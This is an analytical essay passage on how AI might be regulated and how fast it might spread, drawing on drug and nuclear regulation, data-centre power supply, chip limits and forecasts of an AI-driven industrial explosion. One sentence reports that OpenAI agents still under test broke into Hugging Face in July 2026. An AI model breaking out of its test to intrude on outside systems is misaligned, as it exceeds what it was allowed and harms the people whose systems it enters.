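A reader of AI Impacts' case studies thought that drug development was a closer model for AI than nuclear power. Governments regulate drug research as well as the drugs themselves. For AI, a rule about the product might forbid a company to release a model that helps people commit crimes. A rule about research would also have to cover training, and might forbid the company to have a model at any point that is both good at crime and willing to help with it. The reader admitted that such a rule would be hard to write precisely.

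AI Impacts replied that medicine has a partial answer to this. An ethics board uses its own judgment to review proposed experiments on people, so the law doesn't have to list everything it forbids. But the board needs to know what to look for, and it isn't obvious who would know that about a new kind of AI.

The drug model is also useful because it works in stages. A company tests a new drug on a few volunteers before it tries hundreds, and on hundreds before it tries thousands. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer train a somewhat larger model only after studying the last one. Amodei's proposal to wait before a much stronger model helps build its successor is a step in this direction. But unlike an experimental drug, an AI system can act outside its test. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so stages would protect people only if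 the tests were secure.

Nuclear regulators control research, and even a test reactor needs a licence. But a small test reactor is much less dangerous than a fleet of large power stations, whereas the most capable AI system at any moment is probably one that a company is still testing.

### Slow adoption for ordinary reasons

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most people in this debate exaggerate how fast AI will change things. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI's large economic effects will take decades, because organisations change slowly and people demand that important systems be safe.

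Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages that people tend to treat as one. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Diffusion, the slow stage, is when people start using the product and then change how they work to get the most out of it. Narayanan emphasises the gap between models and products, since a model's high score on a test doesn't show that a product built on it is useful.

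If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, regulation slows AI less than it slowed reactors, but other obstacles also slow its spread. Whatever the law says about AI, a hospital adopting it has to retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and connect the software to its records. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to make society more resilient. They oppose confining AI to a few trusted companies because they think this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed.

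The figures for 2026 fit poorly with part of this argument. Generative AI reached 53% of the population in three years, according to Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow*, and the cost of running a model fell 280-fold from 2022. The main providers of AI models told the IEA that their active users had tripled in a year and their revenue had grown fivefold. Revenue per active user therefore rose by about two-thirds, so people probably kept using AI after first trying it.

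But a person who asks a chatbot for recipes counts as a user, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about organisations. The evidence on organisations supports their claim better. When the IEA surveyed energy companies, the biggest obstacle to using more AI was a lack of digital skills, which is the sort of ordinary difficulty Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

AI has spread among individuals much faster than solar panels did, while big organisations are still working out what to do with it. Their slowness provides some time if the fear is sudden mass unemployment, but much less protection against the dangers that worry supporters of a pause, because an AI company that uses its own models to build better ones doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt them.

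### What powers the new data centres

AI also has a literal connection to reactors and solar panels, because it runs on electricity. Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity. That was 17% more than the year before, and electricity use at sites built mainly for AI rose by 50%. The IEA expects the total to nearly double by 2030.

Most data centres get their power from the local grid, whatever its mix of sources. Their owners also sign contracts to buy the output of particular wind and solar farms. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate deals for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. But a solar farm may be hundreds of miles from the data centre and produces nothing at night, when gas or coal often fills in. A company's contracts can therefore make its power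 look much cleaner than what its data centres actually use.

| Source | Use for data centres, 2025–2026 | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Most sites | 5 to 10 years in many places |
| Gas plants on site | Over 100 gigawatts planned, about 6 under construction | About 5 years for a new turbine |
| Solar and wind, some with batteries | Contracts for over 40 terawatt-hours a year signed in 2025 | 2 to 3 years, plus any wait for the grid |
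| Existing reactors | Amazon and Meta have signed contracts | None, but no new plant either |
| Restarted reactors | 835 megawatts at Three Mile Island for Microsoft | About 3 years |
| Small modular reactors | 45 gigawatts of conditional deals | First plants due around 2030 |

A data centre that takes two years to build can wait five years or more for a grid connection, so many American developers are planning their own gas plants. One site in Tennessee began with more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines, then cut back when it got a grid connection and batteries.

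Gas on site isn't an easy solution, because turbines break down and need maintenance. A one-gigawatt data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of them to be as reliable as the grid. The IEA used satellite images to track 50 gigawatts of planned projects, and found in February 2026 that construction hadn't started on three-quarters of that capacity. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030.

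Solar with batteries can be quicker. At EIA's price for American solar farms and the 2025 price of grid batteries, a system like the one planned in the United Arab Emirates would cost about $9,800 per kilowatt of steady power. That is expensive for a power plant, but only about a fifth of the cost of the data centre itself. The system also needs a lot of land in a very sunny place.

The reactor deals get a lot of attention, partly because one involves Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from the plant's Unit 1, which its owner aims to restart in 2027. Unit 1 is the twin of the reactor that melted in 1979. Amazon has contracted for up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which was already running. A contract like Amazon's may help keep an old reactor open, but until somebody builds another plant, it mostly moves electricity from other customers to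 Amazon.

New reactors have a smaller role in powering data centres than news coverage suggests. The IEA expects renewables to supply over 200 terawatt-hours of the growth in data centres' electricity use between 2025 and 2030, gas nearly as much, and nuclear power about 45 terawatt-hours. Conditional deals for small reactors total 45 gigawatts, or 150 units of 300 megawatts each, but the first commercial small reactors aren't due until around 2030.

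Guerra and Khlaaf, whose report for the AI Now Institute opposed the recent changes at the NRC, doubt that anyone should rush reactors for the sake of AI. They worry about approving designs with no safety record, and most of the designs in these deals have never run commercially. If they are right about the danger, AI companies would do better to use solar, gas and existing plants this decade and not rush the new reactors. The companies would lose little by waiting, because hardly any of those reactors could supply them before 2030 anyway.

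### Whether power is slowing AI

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. Nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data centres that American developers planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation because of a shortage of electrical equipment, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. It puts the wait for a transformer at four or five years, though the IEA's average is two to three. Munis (2026), in *‘A bend in the trajectory’*, reports that developers added only 25 gigawatts to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, about half the earlier rate.

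Plans are a poor measure, though, because developers apply in several places and build in only one. Many projects would be cancelled even with unlimited power. By January 2026, data centres and other large users in Texas had asked to connect over 230 gigawatts, while the state has never used more than 85 gigawatts at once.

According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record power capacity for a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the world's AI data centres reached a total of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's researchers think power is less of a bottleneck than most people believe.

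An AI company can afford electricity at more than three times the usual price, though no aluminium smelter could. Suppose the company has to generate its own at $200 per megawatt-hour when it could have bought it from a cheap grid at $60. If its data centre runs at 70% of capacity, each kilowatt of capacity uses about 6.1 megawatt-hours a year, so the company pays roughly $860 a year more per kilowatt. That is about 2% of the roughly $45,000 it spent to build each kilowatt.

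Grids also have spare capacity, because they have to be big enough for the busiest hours of the year and much of that capacity is idle at other times. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) describes a Duke University report which found that American grids could take roughly 100 gigawatts of new data centres without new power plants or lines, if the data centres cut their use when demand is highest.

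Chips may currently be a tighter limit than power. AI chips need specialized memory, and analysts cited by the IEA think factories can make enough for about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. That would raise the world total from 30 gigawatts to about 55 at the end of 2026 and 80 a year later. Computing power would grow faster, because newer chips do more with each watt. It would multiply by very roughly 2.5 in the first year and 2 in the second. It had been multiplying by 3.3 a year, so if the memory estimate is right, AI's growth would slow somewhat even if electricity were free.

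In China, plentiful electricity hasn't made up for a lack of the best chips. In *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, ruima cites an estimate by the bank Macquarie that China's AI industry will need only 1–5% as much power by 2030 as the country added in the past five years. For the United States, the figure is 50–70%. Yet Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has just 7% of the computing power of the world's largest data centre, which is in Tennessee.

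Power shortages delay particular sites and raise costs, but they haven't yet slowed AI nearly as much as high costs slowed reactors. Governments can't count on the grid to slow AI, but they could use it deliberately, because a company that wants a gigawatt has to ask someone for it. The utility AEP Ohio has already stopped connecting new data centres, though only because its grid couldn't take any more. As AI policy, this would be imprecise, because the same buildings train new models and run old ones for customers, and cutting off their power would stop both.

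### How fast industry might grow

All of these forecasts assume that people keep building power plants at roughly the usual speed. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, ask what would happen if AI could build them. They call it a rough research note and say they are not very confident in its methods.

They imagine three stages:

- AI directs human workers. It watches through cameras, advises each worker and plans whole factories. Better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold.
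- Robots replace the workers. Factories full of robots can then make more robots and more factories, without people.
- Very small machines, closer in size to bacteria, build things even faster.

The argument depends mostly on how long the robots take to double in number. Davidson and Hadshar first estimate this by comparing the annual output of American factories with the value of their buildings and equipment. The output is worth about half as much, so factories that made only more factories would double in two years. Davidson and Hadshar then allow for better management by AI, which lowers the estimate to a year or less.

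After that, growth speeds up, because practice makes robots cheaper to build. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the robot population will double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. Take three as a middle value and start with a doubling time of one year. Three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. In general, if the doubling time starts at T years and halves after every n doublings, the total time is

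nT × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2nT

which here is six years. On paper the number of robots becomes infinite at that point. In practice some physical limit stops it first, and Davidson and Hadshar think the doubling time might get as short as days or weeks, since fruit flies and rats can breed that fast. (One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* asked why anyone should treat evolution as a speed limit.)

Davidson and Hadshar cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as physical goods that have doubled about every two years. They also argue that the world has room to use 1,000 to 10,000 times as much energy as it does now.

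The solar example is roughly right about speed but slightly overstates it. At 2025's growth rate of 30%, solar output doubles in about 2.6 years. Small differences in doubling time matter in the formula. With a doubling time of three years, the explosion takes 18 years, or 30 if growth also takes five doublings to speed up.

A more serious problem is that solar grew quickly while it was a small part of a large economy. The rest of the economy supplied the glass, aluminium, workers and loans. The world's total electricity use rose by only 3% in 2025, a rate at which it would double in about 23 years. If every industry tried to double in two years, none could draw materials, workers or money from the others. Davidson and Hadshar say that early growth would be easier because it could take over existing factories, which implies that growth gets harder later.

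Solar's history doesn't show the predicted acceleration either. The cost of installing solar has fallen by 88% since 2010, or about three halvings. Under the theory, growth should have become eight times faster, but solar output was growing faster in 2017 than it is now. This isn't a fair test of the whole theory, because solar panels don't build solar panels, and people stop buying them when midday power is nearly worthless. Still, the record of energy technologies supports the theory's starting speed much better than the acceleration it predicts afterward.

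Davidson and Hadshar's own method also gives a much longer doubling time for power plants than for the average factory. By EIA's figures, one kilowatt of an American solar farm costs $1,379 and produces about $120 worth of electricity a year, so it takes more than 11 years to produce its own value. A reactor takes more than 10, not counting the cost of fuel and staff. The whole system could still double faster than every 11 years, because factories make the panels. But robots need power plants as well as factories, so an estimate that counts only factories will be too fast. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slow improvement in some other kind of equipment might hold back growth, and power plants seem a likely example.

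AI might change those numbers. Much of the money spent on American reactors went to engineers, supervisors, and workers who were waiting for materials or redoing a job. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage would provide better planning, which might help reactors more than solar farms, since solar farms are already simple to build.

The upper limit on energy use is lower than it sounds. People use about 20 trillion watts, which Davidson and Hadshar put at one ten-thousandth of the sunlight reaching the Earth. To collect a thousand times as much with panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity, you would have to cover half the Earth's surface, and less than a third of that surface is land. A hundredfold increase would still take an area about the size of North America. That leaves room for enormous growth, but people would surely object long before it reached the physical limit.

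In sharp contrast to Davidson and Hadshar, the IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI will raise the world's energy use in 2035 by only 1–4%. The estimates differ because the IEA starts with the tasks that AI makes office workers better at, whereas Davidson and Hadshar assume machines that can do every physical job. The energy figures for 2025 and 2026 show no sign of an industrial explosion beginning, but they wouldn't yet, since capable robots have to come first.

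An industrial expansion driven by AI would be much easier to see than the copying of a model. It would need mines, factories and power plants on a scale nobody could hide, and governments already decide who may build those. Davidson and MacAskill suggest in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that authoritarian governments might have an advantage at this stage, and that a country could lose the race to build advanced AI but win the race to use it in industry. China would start that second race well ahead. In 2023 it added 355 gigawatts of electrical capacity and the United States added 29, according to the technology writer Azeem Azhar.
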